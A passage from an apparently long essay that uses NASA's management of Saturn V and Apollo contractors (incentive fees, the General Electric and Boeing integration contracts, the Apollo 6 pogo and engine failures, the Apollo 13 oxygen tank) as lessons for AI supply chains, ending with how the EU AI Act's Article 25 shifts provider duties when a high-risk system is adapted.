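If bad welding adds $1 million in repairs, a contractor with a fixed fee loses nothing directly. A contractor with the incentive fee loses $200,000, and NASA pays the other $800,000. NASA therefore carried most of the cost of failure under either arrangement.

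An incentive contract also gives the contractor a reason to inflate the target. If the contractor in the example had persuaded NASA to accept a target of $110 million, a final cost of $90 million would look like a saving of $20 million and earn a fee of $10 million instead of $8 million.

Something like this happened on a small scale with the first stage, whose contract NASA converted to an incentive fee in December 1965. According to GAO's *Overstatement of Contract Target Cost for First Stage of Saturn V*, Boeing's target costs were about $2.6 million too high, which raised the fee it could earn by about $695,000. Boeing had included 74 fuel ducts when its records showed it needed 67. It had also priced 25 valves at about $5,300 each after negotiating a price of about $4,100.

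Boeing disputed most of the findings. It argued, for example, that four of the extra ducts were cancelled orders, for which it had included only the supplier's estimated termination charges. NASA accepted many of the criticisms and planned to seek a price adjustment, but defended an order for six spare valves as insurance against a second supplier failing. The sums were small for a contract that eventually reached about $1 billion, but GAO had examined only about a third of the proposed material costs and none of the labour or overheads. To use financial incentives well, NASA needed to know what the parts should cost as well as how they worked.

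NASA could not set a credible target for the S-II. Phillips recommended delaying an incentive contract until the programme was under control and North American had submitted a responsible proposal. The supplier that most needed to improve therefore had the weakest financial incentive to do so, although its contract later included a limited award for good management. NASA had promised to reimburse North American's costs, but that had not led the company to provide reliable information either. In October 1965 the division submitted a cost proposal that Mueller called "shocking" given its projections a month earlier.

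NASA's managers also disagreed about whether more money would help. Rudolph concluded that the S-II had been badly underfunded and paid for more overtime, staff and research. Phillips's team had just argued that the division would do better with fewer people. Allen's experience in Mississippi supports Phillips. Within about six months he had replaced 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, with a normal five-day week, and he said the schedule did not suffer. But he was running a test site, and extra money may have been more useful in a factory where workers were still learning how to weld the tanks.

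In a later NASA project, the supplier agreed to bear the cost. Robert Aller, who had overseen the project, a network of satellites for relaying data from other spacecraft, gave its history in Hoban's *Issues in NASA Program and Project Management* (1989). In 1976 NASA bought the network as a service from Western Union at a fixed price, with no payment until the service began. When radio interference threatened the design, NASA could change what it required of the service but could not tell the company how to redesign the system. As costs grew, the company found it cheaper to reduce backup equipment and risk the penalties for poor performance. In 1982 NASA agreed to pay for the operating phase on a cost-plus-award-fee basis, which gave NASA more flexibility. A hospital that buys a triage model as a finished service is closer to NASA's position in this project than to Marshall's.

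### Whose fault was it?

The more closely an integrator directs a supplier, the more easily the supplier can blame the integrator when something goes wrong. Boeing's work on the first stage is an extreme case. By the summer of 1962, almost 500 Boeing engineers and technicians were working at Marshall, which had already decided the stage's main features. Milton Rosen, a senior official at NASA headquarters, concluded that any mistakes in that stage would have had to be Marshall's.

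Responsibility for the S-II was harder to assign. Marshall's orders to save weight made the stage more difficult to build, and Rudolph's view that the stage had lacked money implied that NASA, as well as the contractor, had failed. Within his own office, the S-II project manager reported adequate progress while the staff who monitored the whole programme saw warning signs. Greer thought there were so many Marshall engineers and instructions that red tape slowed North American's attempts to catch up. Phillips's team complained that the division expected step-by-step direction from NASA, a habit that constant supervision may have encouraged.

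Rees replied that supervising contractors loosely had not worked well. He thought the amount of supervision should depend on how difficult and novel the work was, and on how much the government agency knew about it. He said contractors resented close supervision at first but accepted it once they saw the benefits. George Stoner, who ran Boeing's work on the first stage, had once asked von Braun why Marshall was picking on his company. He later agreed that working closely at the start had prevented dead ends, production problems and cost overruns.

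Boeing's stage had fewer troubles than North American's, which supports Rees. But Boeing worked with kerosene rather than liquid hydrogen and largely escaped the weight cuts, so supervision was only one of the differences. Rees was also defending a system he had helped to run. His reply addressed whether supervision prevented failures, but not who should answer for the ones that still occurred.

Phillips's distinction between advice and orders offers a partial answer, because it makes each organization accountable for the decisions it made rather than for a whole stage of the rocket. North American chose the crew that burst the tank in Mississippi and wrote the procedures they followed, so it had to answer for both. Marshall had to answer for the decision to take weight out of the S-II, because no contractor could have made or refused that trade-off for the whole rocket.

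## General Electric and Boeing: hiring a contractor to integrate its rivals' work

Marshall could supervise North American closely because it was the customer and had no competing business to protect. The organisations behind an AI product may have no such customer, so anyone who integrates their work is likely to be another private firm. NASA tried something similar twice during Apollo, hiring General Electric in 1962 and Boeing in 1967. NASA headquarters in Washington issued both contracts, which covered the spacecraft as well as the rocket.

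### What headquarters wanted from General Electric

Brainerd Holmes, who then ran human spaceflight at headquarters, had to integrate the work of Marshall, the spacecraft centre in Houston and the launch organisation at Cape Canaveral (later the Kennedy Space Center). He did not have enough engineers to do it.

NASA signed a contract with General Electric on 26 February 1962. It eventually cost more than $615 million, much of it for equipment at the launch site. According to Apollo Explorer, the company would develop equipment for checkout, the testing that establishes whether a vehicle is ready to fly, and would assess reliability, mostly by analysing test data. It would also do the integration, which Holmes described to Congress as making sure that whatever crossed an interface was compatible on both sides. His examples were electrical signals and hydraulic fluid flowing from a quarter-inch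 tube into a two-inch pipe. General Electric's teams would work at the NASA centres and in the stage contractors' plants, and report their findings to Holmes's office.

NASA saw the potential conflict of interest and barred General Electric from being a prime contractor, or a direct subcontractor to one, for Apollo's rocket stages or spacecraft unless NASA's top officials made an exception. But the company was still a rival of the firms it would inspect. It had bid to build the Apollo spacecraft and lost to North American in November 1961, three months earlier. Anything its engineers learned in North American's plant might help it win the next competition.

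### How the centres cut the role down

The directors of Marshall and the launch organisation met in Huntsville on 10 April and agreed to oppose the plan, which they thought encroached on their responsibilities. North American, Boeing and Douglas did not want a competitor supervising them.

At the end of May, Holmes conceded that General Electric would work for the centres, with his office coordinating, and would not give orders to stage contractors. These concessions took away most of the authority an integrator needs. In late August, officials from all three centres met to "minimize GE's overall integration role" and agreed that they needed no integration guidance from the company or from headquarters. General Electric's managers joined them the next day and were dismayed to hear this.

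General Electric's engineers got an equally cool reception in the field. *Command Modules and Program Changes*, a chapter in a history of the Apollo spacecraft, quotes the company's Edward Miller as saying of his time in Houston that "they considered us Headquarters spies". The chapter also reports that neither Boeing nor Chrysler, another Saturn contractor, wanted unannounced visits or could see how General Electric might help them. They were promised that all visits would be arranged in advance. Houston's Apollo manager warned General Electric, in capital letters, to do nothing without a work order from his office. Marshall's resident managers, by contrast, worked inside the plants.

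Some of this opposition was territorial. The centres were happy to have General Electric's help with reliability and checkout, and Marshall asked for more of it, but the centres objected to an outsider having authority over how they put their vehicles together. The stage contractors had a better argument, since a competitor would have had access to their files.

A second company, Bellcomm, had similar trouble without the same commercial conflict. AT&T set it up in March 1962, at NASA's request, to give Holmes a group of systems engineers. It never had more than 200 people and manufactured nothing. Many people in Houston called its staff spies too. They also complained that Bellcomm's engineers were not always present when plans changed, and so sometimes gave headquarters out-of-date information that the centres then had to correct. Bellcomm still produced useful studies of almost every part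 of Apollo, but its experience suggests that an integrator without a competing product can still fail if it does not keep up with the builders' work.

NASA settled the argument in August 1963. General Electric kept its work on checkout and reliability and served headquarters as a management consultant and data processor, but it would not manage the vehicle's development. Nearly a thousand people eventually worked under the contract, more than half of them in Daytona Beach, Florida, where they designed and assembled checkout equipment.

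### Authority came from the contract

Panels of engineers from the three centres did much of the integration instead. According to *Apollo Integration*, a chapter of the launch-site history, von Braun wrote in December 1963 that the panels were the only effective way to work out detailed technical problems between centres. The centres had come together partly because they wanted to keep General Electric out.

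But the panels needed someone above them. The three centre directors had been settling disputes among themselves, and von Braun thought they sometimes passed up the best solution to reach a compromise. He discussed this with headquarters in May 1963, and their talks led to the Panel Review Board, which headquarters ran. Von Braun was therefore willing to accept an arbiter from outside Marshall, as long as it was part of NASA. At its first meeting, the board abolished two of the many coordination groups and put several others under existing panels.

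A dispute with Douglas shows why General Electric would have struggled even if the centres had been friendlier. In 1961 Douglas was building an upper stage for the Saturn I. The launch team wanted to load the stage's propellant by remote, automated control, while Douglas wanted to finish the loading by hand. After two meetings the launch team believed the company had agreed to automation, but when one of the team's engineers visited Douglas that September, he found that it had designed its control panels for manual loading. The launch team got its way in October only after Marshall intervened.

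Douglas later questioned whether the launch team had the right to reject its work. Douglas gave in when Lee James, Marshall's manager for that rocket, told the company's management that the launch centre was responsible for the quality of the stage's equipment at the Cape. The launch team belonged to NASA and knew a great deal about launching rockets, but Douglas listened to Marshall because Marshall held the contract. General Electric, a private competitor with no power to give orders, would have had even less influence than the launch team.

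### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad, killing astronauts Virgil "Gus" Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. North American had built the spacecraft.

NASA's leaders told Congress that the Apollo 1 hatch took 90 seconds to open and that the crew died within 20 seconds, according to a 1967 article in Time's *Space* section. They said the cabin materials had passed flammability tests in pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, but nobody had tested them at the 16 pounds used on the pad. Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, said that earlier ground tests and six years of successful flights had "dulled" people's alertness to fire. North American had built the cabin, but NASA had approved the design and had more experience of human spaceflight than any of its contractors.

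The inquiries also brought Phillips's 1965 review of North American to the attention of Congress. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations* (1968) called the review a proper management action and praised its thoroughness, but said NASA had not made clear why its centres let the situation get so bad before they acted. NASA's witnesses testified that the problems in the review had nothing to do with the fire. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and the committee reported the claim as testimony, not as a finding. The question of why the centres did not act sooner would apply to any integrator whose supplier had been failing for a long time.

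The contractor, by then called North American Rockwell, compensated the families of the astronauts killed in the fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Challenger Families Get Settlement*, Grissom's widow waited four years to sue. The company settled with her for $350,000 and paid $150,000 to each of the other two families. Another account puts the Grissom settlement at $300,000. Because the company settled out of court, no judge or jury decided how to divide the fault between it and NASA.

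### Boeing's contract

Before the fire, NASA had planned to hire North American to help integrate the complete Apollo vehicle. Afterwards it chose Boeing. According to another article in Time's *Space* section, James Webb presented this to Congress partly as a way of narrowing North American's job, so that the company could concentrate on one standard spacecraft while Boeing put the spacecraft and rocket together.

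The new arrangement was called the Technical Integration and Evaluation contract. Evaluation meant checking that the hardware could do what the mission required. At Kennedy the work fell into twelve areas:

- programme integration, programme control and programme assurance
- engineering evaluation and mission analysis
- interface and configuration management
- safety, testing and logistics
- reviews to certify designs and reviews of readiness to fly
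- support for a systems engineering team that covered all of Apollo

Boeing's staff could investigate and recommend, but they could not supervise other contractors, and NASA still made the final technical decisions. Apollo Explorer puts the contract's cost at $73 million in one year. Boeing sent 771 people to Kennedy, a sixth of all the staff it brought to NASA's sites, so the contract must have involved about 4,600 people.

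Boeing also built the Saturn V's first stage, so one part of the company had to check the work of another. By February 1969, according to Apollo Explorer, Boeing was also supervising the ground support equipment for every stage. If that equipment did not connect properly to the first stage, Boeing would have been responsible for both and for advising NASA on the problem.

### Mueller's defence

The House Committee on Government Operations' *Investigation of the Boeing-Tie Contract* (1968) contains a 15 July 1968 hearing on the contract's cost. George Mueller, who had succeeded Holmes, explained that NASA chose Boeing because the company was already helping to integrate the Saturn V and the contract extended that work. By his account, Marshall was not the sole integrator. It was still responsible for the rocket, but by then it was paying Boeing, one of its stage contractors, to do part of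 the integration.

Boeing's familiarity with the rocket was a good reason to think it could do the job, but not a reason for NASA to trust its assessment of its own work. When one of the committee's staff brought up the company's problems with its own share of Apollo, Mueller replied in effect that "nothing succeeds like success". He thought that if the programme succeeded, the country would stop questioning particular contracts. He may have been right about the politics, but a Moon landing could not show whether Boeing had judged its own stage honestly, since a good stage could have flown well either way.

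The government had already considered this kind of conflict in April 1962, when a group under the federal budget director, David Bell, reported to President Kennedy on research contracts. Webb was a member of the group. The text in *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of historical documents, describes a widely accepted standard that a firm with a contract for technical advice should not then seek to develop or supply major items connected with it. Boeing's case was slightly different because it had its stage contract first. The Defense Department's stricter rule barred a firm from being general systems engineer for a project and also making components for it. Even if Boeing was only an adviser, as NASA could argue, it would still have been judging its own hardware.

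Many people at Kennedy thought Boeing's contract was too much like General Electric's. Apollo Explorer calls the comparison unfair because General Electric's role would have been permanent and would have given it access to its competitors' files, whereas Boeing's contract had a specific purpose and NASA renewed it each year. The annual renewal made the arrangement easier to end. But Boeing's staff also needed data from other contractors, and General Electric, unlike Boeing, had never been asked to inspect a rocket stage of its own.

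### What Boeing's staff found

The most serious fault that Apollo Explorer describes involved pipes at the launch site. Insulation had hidden their colour coding, and workers had put the wrong labels on sources of propellant and gas. Boeing's team discovered the error, which might have caused a disaster. The team also found faulty equipment, tracked late deliveries, sped up changes after tests and helped shorten the overlong interface documents.

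None of these examples is a fault in Boeing's own first stage, where the team's independence mattered most. The team may have found faults there, or there may have been few to find.

In other respects the contract was a disappointment at Kennedy. Boeing had expanded so fast that the quality of its work was uneven, and other contractors and NASA staff were slow to give it data. Many people in the middle and lower ranks thought they could have done the work themselves and that the contract was meant to impress Congress. Apollo Explorer concludes that the contract's exact contribution is difficult to assess, and gives more weight to a change in attitude after the fire, when people at Kennedy were much more aware of how easily things could go wrong.

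Houston had a different view, at least at first. *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a chronology of the programme, records that in July 1967 the Houston centre's director, Robert Gilruth, asked for 373 Boeing staff instead of the 250 originally planned. He later said the centre had badly needed the extra engineers. One of their tasks was to search the spacecraft for sneak circuits, which are unintended electrical paths that can switch something on or off at the wrong time. Houston had wanted this done for some time but had nobody available. Kennedy believed it already had the people it needed, which probably explains much of the difference.

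Gilruth was less enthusiastic about relying on contractors in the long run. When Mueller asked in late 1968 about phasing out such support contracts, Gilruth agreed that Apollo could not have managed without them. But he thought Houston should have had more engineers of its own, and admitted that it had been very weak in systems engineering. NASA ended Boeing's integration contract in 1970.

### Two Air Force alternatives

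The US Air Force had been dealing with the same problem since the 1950s. For some weapons, including the B-58 bomber and the Bomarc anti-aircraft missile, a single prime contractor integrated and tested the whole system and hired the subcontractors. The Air Force therefore had one firm to hold accountable, and that firm could give its suppliers orders because it was their customer. But the firm was still judging its own work and the work of suppliers it had chosen.

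The Air Force hired a new, separate company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to do the systems engineering and technical direction for its long-range ballistic missiles, and barred it from making hardware. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) explains that in 1954 the missile programme was behind, urgent and very complex, and that few people had mastered all the technologies involved.

The ban did not remove the conflict of interest, because most of Ramo-Wooldridge's money came from Thompson Products, which made missile components. The two companies merged in 1958 to form TRW. The systems engineers, now in a subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories, helped the Air Force evaluate other companies' bids. TRW put internal barriers between these engineers and the rest of the business, but competitors still complained of an unfair advantage. TRW was unhappy too, because the ban limited the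 contracts it could bid for.

In June 1960 a non-profit organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, took over much of this role. The Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Corp.: Profile Low, Power Great* described it in 1985 as a body that built no hardware, could not hold prime contracts and was meant to have no stake in the programmes it advised on. It was independent of the manufacturers, but more than 90 percent of its revenue came from its Air Force contract, so it might have found it hard to tell the Air Force that a favourite programme was a mistake.

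| Integrator | Did it also build major hardware for the project? | Could it direct the other builders? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marshall | Yes, including some first stages | Yes, through its contracts |
| General Electric, after May 1962 | No stages or spacecraft | No |
| Boeing, from 1967 | Yes, the first stage | No |
| Single prime contractor | Yes | Yes, as their customer |
| Ramo-Wooldridge | No, but its main backer made missile parts | Yes, on the Air Force's behalf |

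Boeing had the weakest position in the table because it had a stake in the result and no power over the other companies. Marshall had also built hardware, but it did not profit from that work or compete with the stage contractors for the next order.

The Air Force could give Ramo-Wooldridge so much authority partly because it had no large group of government engineers, like Marshall's, who already thought of the job as theirs. A hospital buying an AI triage assistant would probably be in a similar position. Its staff might welcome an outside integrator or auditor more readily than Marshall welcomed General Electric, but they would also find it harder to tell whether the outsider had done the work well.

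## Apollo 6: faults that tests of separate parts had missed

An integrator depends on tests, and most tests of the Saturn V covered single parts. On 4 April 1968 NASA launched the second Saturn V on Apollo 6, a flight without a crew. The rocket shook along its length during the first stage's burn, two of the second stage's five engines stopped early, and the third stage's engine failed to restart in orbit. The contractors' tests of their hardware had not caught these faults.

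The first Saturn V had flown so well in November 1967 that NASA planned to put astronauts on the third if the second succeeded. Both flights were "all-up" tests, meaning every stage was live from the first launch. Von Braun's team was used to testing rockets step by step, and Bilstein reports that its senior staff were shocked when George Mueller proposed the all-up method in 1963. Arthur Rudolph tried to change Mueller's mind by showing him a model of the Saturn V next to a much simpler missile, but Mueller replied, "So what?" Mueller's method saved time and let engineers see early how the whole rocket behaved.

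### A vibration that no single part caused

Pogo, named after the pogo stick, is a lengthwise vibration that a rocket's structure, propellant lines and engines sustain together. A small change in thrust makes the rocket stretch or compress. This changes the pressure in the liquid oxygen lines, so slightly more or less oxygen reaches the engines. The thrust then changes again, which pushes on the structure again. Normally the vibration dies away, but if the structure and the oxygen lines have nearly the same natural frequency, each push can arrive at the right moment to add to the last.

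Small differences in this feedback greatly change how strongly a rocket shakes. If a hypothetical rocket vibrates five times a second and each vibration is 5 percent larger than the one before, the shaking is more than 11 times as strong after ten seconds. If each vibration is 5 percent smaller, the shaking falls to less than a tenth of its original strength in the same time.

About two minutes after Apollo 6 launched, the vibration frequency of the whole rocket came close to that of its first-stage engines. The F-1 engines tended to vibrate about 5.5 times a second. The rocket's frequency changed as its tanks emptied, and it peaked at 5.25 times a second at around 125 seconds. Larsen's *NASA Experience with Pogo in Human Spaceflight Vehicles* reports that the strongest shaking at the command module, where astronauts would have sat, was 0.6 times the force of gravity (0.6 g). NASA had allowed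 only 0.25 g on Gemini, its earlier two-man spacecraft. Von Braun said that a crew would have returned safely, but NASA has since written that they would have felt severe vibrations and might have been injured.

Rocketdyne built the engines and Boeing built the first stage, but the structure's vibration frequency also depended on everything stacked above that stage. Each company could truthfully say that its part had worked. The F-1 engines' average thrust was within 0.2 percent of the prediction, and Urquhart (2010) notes in *Selected Saturn V History* that the first stage's propulsion systems performed satisfactorily on both flights.

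The stage contractors had certified that their designs would be free of pogo. According to Larsen, they had based their calculations on inadequate data. Engineers had sent pressure pulses through the engines' pumps to see the effect on the propellant lines' frequency, but had neglected the pumps' tendency to amplify the pulses.

Two changes had also made the second rocket more prone to pogo than the first. Urquhart reports that rigid oxygen ducts had replaced flexible ones, which were difficult to manufacture but had helped to protect the first flight. The second rocket also carried a more realistic model of the lunar module. Larsen puts the net difference in the spacecraft's weight at only 100 pounds, yet the changes to the spacecraft increased the feedback by more than 50 percent. A reviewer who checked whether the new ducts fitted or the rocket could lift the new payload would have had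 no reason to object to either change. Interface control documents had the same limitation, because each described a single boundary and pogo was a loop that ran through several.

NASA already had reason to worry about pogo. The Titan II, the Air Force missile that launched Gemini, had shaken badly on its first test flight in 1962. Its manufacturer, Martin, suspected the oxidizer lines and fitted them with gas-filled standpipes to absorb the pressure changes. On the first flight with the standpipes, the vibration rose to 5 g and the engine shut down early.

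A team from the non-profit Aerospace Corporation worked out why. Pressure changes in the fuel lines were also driving the vibration, and pressure changes in the oxidizer lines had partly cancelled them out. Martin had removed this cancellation by damping the oxidizer lines alone. This sensible repair to one part had made the whole missile worse, which nobody could have predicted without a model that included both sets of lines. With devices on both sets, a flight in November 1963 shook at only 0.11 g.

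Even so, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, nobody expected a similar problem with the larger rocket. When engineers went back to the data from the first flight of the complete Saturn V, they found a weaker pogo vibration that they had overlooked because the flight had gone so well.

### The igniter line that only failed in a vacuum

The J-2 engines on the second and third stages each had a small igniter with its own liquid-hydrogen fuel line. The line had a bellows near each end, a pleated section that let the line expand and contract. A protective metal braid covered each bellows.

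On Apollo 6, the hydrogen line to the igniter of the second stage's engine 2 cracked and leaked. With less hydrogen reaching the igniter, the mixture there contained too much oxygen and burned extremely hot. The burning mixture eroded the injector, which feeds propellant into the engine, until part of the high-pressure oxygen system broke open.

Engineers from Marshall and Rocketdyne could soon tell that the line had failed, but not why. They tested similar lines at higher pressures, flow rates and vibration levels than expected in flight, and the lines survived. Rocketdyne then put eight of them in a vacuum chamber and pumped liquid hydrogen through them at normal rates and pressures. All eight broke in less than 100 seconds, each at a bellows.

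The flow of hydrogen had made the bellows vibrate. On the ground, the cold hydrogen liquefied the surrounding air, and some of this liquid collected between the bellows and the braid and damped the vibration. In space there was no air to liquefy. NASA's *50 Years Ago* attributes the protection to frost, but Bilstein's more detailed account describes liquid air.

A more severe version of the original test would not have exposed the fault, because the test conditions protected the part. A base model can likewise pass tests that differ in some important way from its eventual use. But this was a weakness in one company's component, and Rocketdyne could have found it with its own vacuum test, so the right test conditions mattered more here than having an integrator.

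### How the crossed wires stopped a healthy engine

The second stage lost one engine because of the leak and another because of a wiring mistake. Each engine's oxygen line had a prevalve, a large valve that could cut off the supply from the tank. Somebody had swapped the control connections for the prevalves of engines 2 and 3, so a command to close one valve would close the other.

| Seconds after launch | What happened |
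| --- | --- |
| About 225 | The igniter's fuel line on engine 2 cracks |
| 319 | Engine 2 loses about 7,600 pounds of thrust but keeps running |
| 412.9 | Pressure switches detect that engine 2 is failing and start its shutdown; the command to close its prevalve goes to engine 3's instead |
| 414.2 | Engine 3 shuts down |
| 576.3 | The other three engines shut down as the oxygen runs out, after the stage has burned 58 seconds longer than planned |

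The closed prevalve cut off oxygen to engine 3. The engine's pressure dropped, and its own switches shut it down without a direct shutdown command. The safety equipment on both engines worked as designed.

Kennedy had tested the prevalves before launch, but had operated them all at the same time, so every valve closed when it should even with two connections swapped. NASA therefore planned to time each engine's prevalve separately on future rockets, and to reinspect or redesign the wiring. Urquhart concludes from the mistake that people should pay attention to details and follow procedures. The new test was probably more useful than that advice, since it could catch the error even if somebody was careless again.

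The double failure also exposed an assumption in the flight program of IBM's Instrument Unit, whose programmers had considered the loss of only one engine. The computer registered that engine 2 had stopped but took no action for engine 3, so at first it calculated the rocket's course as if only one engine had stopped. The rocket pitched up and was at one point 13.4 degrees from its intended attitude. The remaining engines brought it back under control, and once the computer sensed the true acceleration, it steered the rocket towards a usable but lopsided orbit. Some data on the separation of the first two stages was lost because the program had not allowed enough time to play back the recordings after such a long burn.

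The third stage's engine worked well enough to reach orbit, but its igniter line had probably begun to leak too. The engine failed to restart for the trip away from Earth when the computer sent the command. NASA fully achieved nine of the flight's 16 primary objectives.

### Finding the causes

A working group from Marshall, Kennedy and the prime contractors evaluated the flight. More than 2,700 instruments had been transmitting data at the start of the automatic countdown. Temperature sensors in the tail of North American's second stage showed a flow of cold gas near engine 2, which led the investigators to Rocketdyne's fuel line. Data from Douglas's third stage showed the same pattern. Because Rocketdyne's part had failed inside stages built by two other companies, the investigators needed data from all three.

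Pogo required a much larger effort, with a working group that NASA says included more than 1,000 engineers from government and industry. They had to change the frequency of the oxygen lines so that it no longer matched the structure's. One proposal was to let helium trickle into the lines, but tests on a centrifuge showed that the effect would be too strong to control in flight.

The group chose to trap helium in cavities inside the first stage's prevalves. Helium compresses far more easily than liquid oxygen, so it could dampen the pressure changes. The stage already carried helium for its fuel tank, and the prevalves already had suitable cavities. Adding a new device would have been difficult because Boeing had already delivered some of the stages. The Aerospace Corporation checked the analysis independently, and Phillips approved the change on 15 July.

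For the J-2, Rocketdyne replaced the bellows with bends in the line, which could also expand and contract. Both repairs worked in August, when engineers in Mississippi fired a first stage with the helium system and a second stage with the new fuel lines.

The investigators also had to avoid attributing every fault to pogo. About 133 seconds into the flight, while the rocket was shaking, pieces came off the adapter that joined it to the spacecraft. Apollo Explorer reports general agreement that pogo had not directly caused this damage. NASA drilled holes in the adapter to equalise the pressure and added cork to reduce stress from heat.

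### Deciding that the rocket was ready

Webb approved plans for a crew on the next Saturn V on 27 April, about three weeks after Apollo 6 and before anyone had demonstrated the repairs. Phillips had recommended keeping the option of flying without a crew. A Senate committee reported in the same month that NASA had identified the faults "with dispatch". The committee was judging the investigation, since the repairs were still months from a full test.

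Some of the caution came from Marshall. Von Braun asked Mueller for two or three more weeks because so many of his staff were still studying the flight. Later, the main contractors met for two days to discuss the next rocket and seemed close to agreeing that it was ready. Dieter Grau, who ran Marshall's quality laboratory, was uneasy, and von Braun let him check the rocket again. Grau's staff went through its subsystems, interfaces and drawings and found many small mistakes. Grau later said he thought the check was "kind of a life saver."

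Grau's check took extra weeks on a rocket that its builders were nearly ready to approve. He could do it because Marshall had engineers who understood the whole vehicle and a director who could delay the work. A group of suppliers might have found the same mistakes, but none could have insisted on re-examining the others' hardware.

The next Saturn V launched Apollo 8 on 21 December 1968 and sent three astronauts around the Moon. The helium system prevented pogo in the first stage, and the J-2 on the third stage restarted.

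### Pogo returns in the second stage

Apollo 8's commander noticed a different vibration near the end of the second stage's burn. The middle engine and the bottom of the oxygen tank were vibrating together about 18 times a second. The vibration, which some engineers called "mini-pogo", barely affected the cabin, and NASA treated it as a local strain on the engine's supports.

For Apollo 9, NASA raised the pressure in the oxygen tank, expecting this to separate the frequencies. Instead, the vibration grew, reaching 12 g at the engine's mounting. The structure's estimated limit was 15 g. On later flights NASA shut down the middle engine at least a minute early and let the others burn longer, while engineers developed a vibration suppressor for that engine.

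The suppressor was available for Apollo 13, but installing and checking it on the waiting rocket would have been difficult and might have delayed the launch. Engineers' calculations suggested that the vibration would limit itself, as it had before, so NASA flew without the suppressor. During the launch on 11 April 1970, the vibration reached an estimated 34 g before falling pressure triggered the middle engine's shutdown. Larsen reports that the later investigation found the structure could have survived only one more cycle of growth.

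NASA had data from earlier flights, authority over the contractors and a repair ready to install, and it still took the risk. Having one organisation in charge made it possible to correct the fault but did not ensure that NASA would act in time. NASA fitted the suppressor on every later Apollo flight, and this kind of pogo did not return.

### Apollo 13's oxygen tank

Two days after that launch, an oxygen tank in the Apollo 13 spacecraft burst and the crew had to abandon their Moon landing. Marshall was not responsible for the tank. North American built the spacecraft for NASA's Houston centre and bought its oxygen tanks from Beech Aircraft.

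The tank had electric heaters, with switches that were supposed to turn them off before they got too hot. North American originally specified 28 volts, the spacecraft's own supply. The company later raised this to 65 volts so that ground equipment at Kennedy could pressurise the tank faster, but Beech never updated its specification for the switches. NASA's accident review board found that NASA, North American and Beech had all missed the mismatch.

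It did no obvious harm until March 1970, when technicians at Kennedy had trouble emptying the tank and ran the heaters for hours to boil off the oxygen. At 65 volts, the switches probably welded shut as they started to open. The heaters stayed on and damaged the insulation on nearby wires. In space, those wires short-circuited and started a fire inside the tank.

The company making the tank was told of this interface change, but the switches inside, which had to handle the new voltage, were not updated. Marshall might have missed the problem too, since the crossed wires on Apollo 6 had gone unnoticed in a rocket for which it was responsible. In both cases the investigators could get evidence from every organisation involved and trace the fault from one to the next, and NASA could then order changes to the hardware. A test that made the switches open with 65 volts applied would have exposed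 the problem before the accident, but neither the tests that qualified the tank's design nor those on the finished tank had included one.

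## The EU AI Act: how duties move when a model is adapted

When North American raised the voltage for Apollo 13's oxygen tanks, its responsibilities and its supplier's stayed the same. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a company that adapts somebody else's AI system may take on most of the legal duties for it, while the original supplier loses them.

The Act came into force in August 2024 and covers companies that supply AI in the EU, including those with no office there. In June 2026 the EU's lawmakers passed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments rewrote part of Article 25, which divides duties among the firms in an AI supply chain. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a European Commission website, gives the amended text as of 27 July 2026. The duties are meant to prevent harm, and other laws deal with compensation.

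### Separate rules for models and systems

The Act has separate rules for base models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, and for AI systems, the finished products that people use. Firm A's model becomes part of a system when firm B adds components such as the screen where a nurse enters a patient's symptoms.

A model provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The most capable models count as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

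Most of the duties for systems depend on the system's intended purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes the triage of emergency patients. Firm B's assistant is therefore high-risk regardless of the size of the model inside it.

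The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible and ensure the system is appropriately accurate. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. Afterwards it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The hospital, as the deployer, has fewer duties.

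### Three ways to become the provider

The provider of a system is normally the firm that develops it and sells it under its own name. Under Article 25, somebody else becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these events:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- They make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
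- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The hospital could become a provider by putting its own name on firm B's assistant, by retraining the assistant on its patients' records, or by having its nurses use a general chatbot for triage instead.

The chatbot case requires no technical change. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to rank job applicants. That use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it much less clear what happens if some staff start using a general assistant, provided for everyday work, to summarise and compare CVs. A nurse who pasted notes into such an assistant would raise the same problem.

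A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose assessed. If firm B's assessment covers yearly retraining within stated limits, that retraining is not a substantial modification, but it may be one if the assessment leaves it out. Providers therefore have some control over how often they need a new assessment, because they decide how much future change to plan for in the first one.

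Even with this definition, ordinary cases can be hard to decide. Suppose the hospital starts using the assistant for children, although firm B assessed it only for adults. The purpose is still triage, and Schnurr considers the threshold ambiguous when someone expands a use within one entry on the list. But if the assistant is less accurate for children, the change could affect compliance and therefore count as substantial.

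### What the original provider still owes

Once someone else becomes the provider in one of these ways, the original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". If the hospital retrains firm B's assistant and the retraining counts as a substantial modification, firm B loses its provider duties for the hospital's version but keeps them for the version it sells to everyone else.

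Firm B must still cooperate with the hospital. The original Act already required it to give the new provider necessary information, reasonable technical access and other help. The 2026 amendments add that, where relevant, this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

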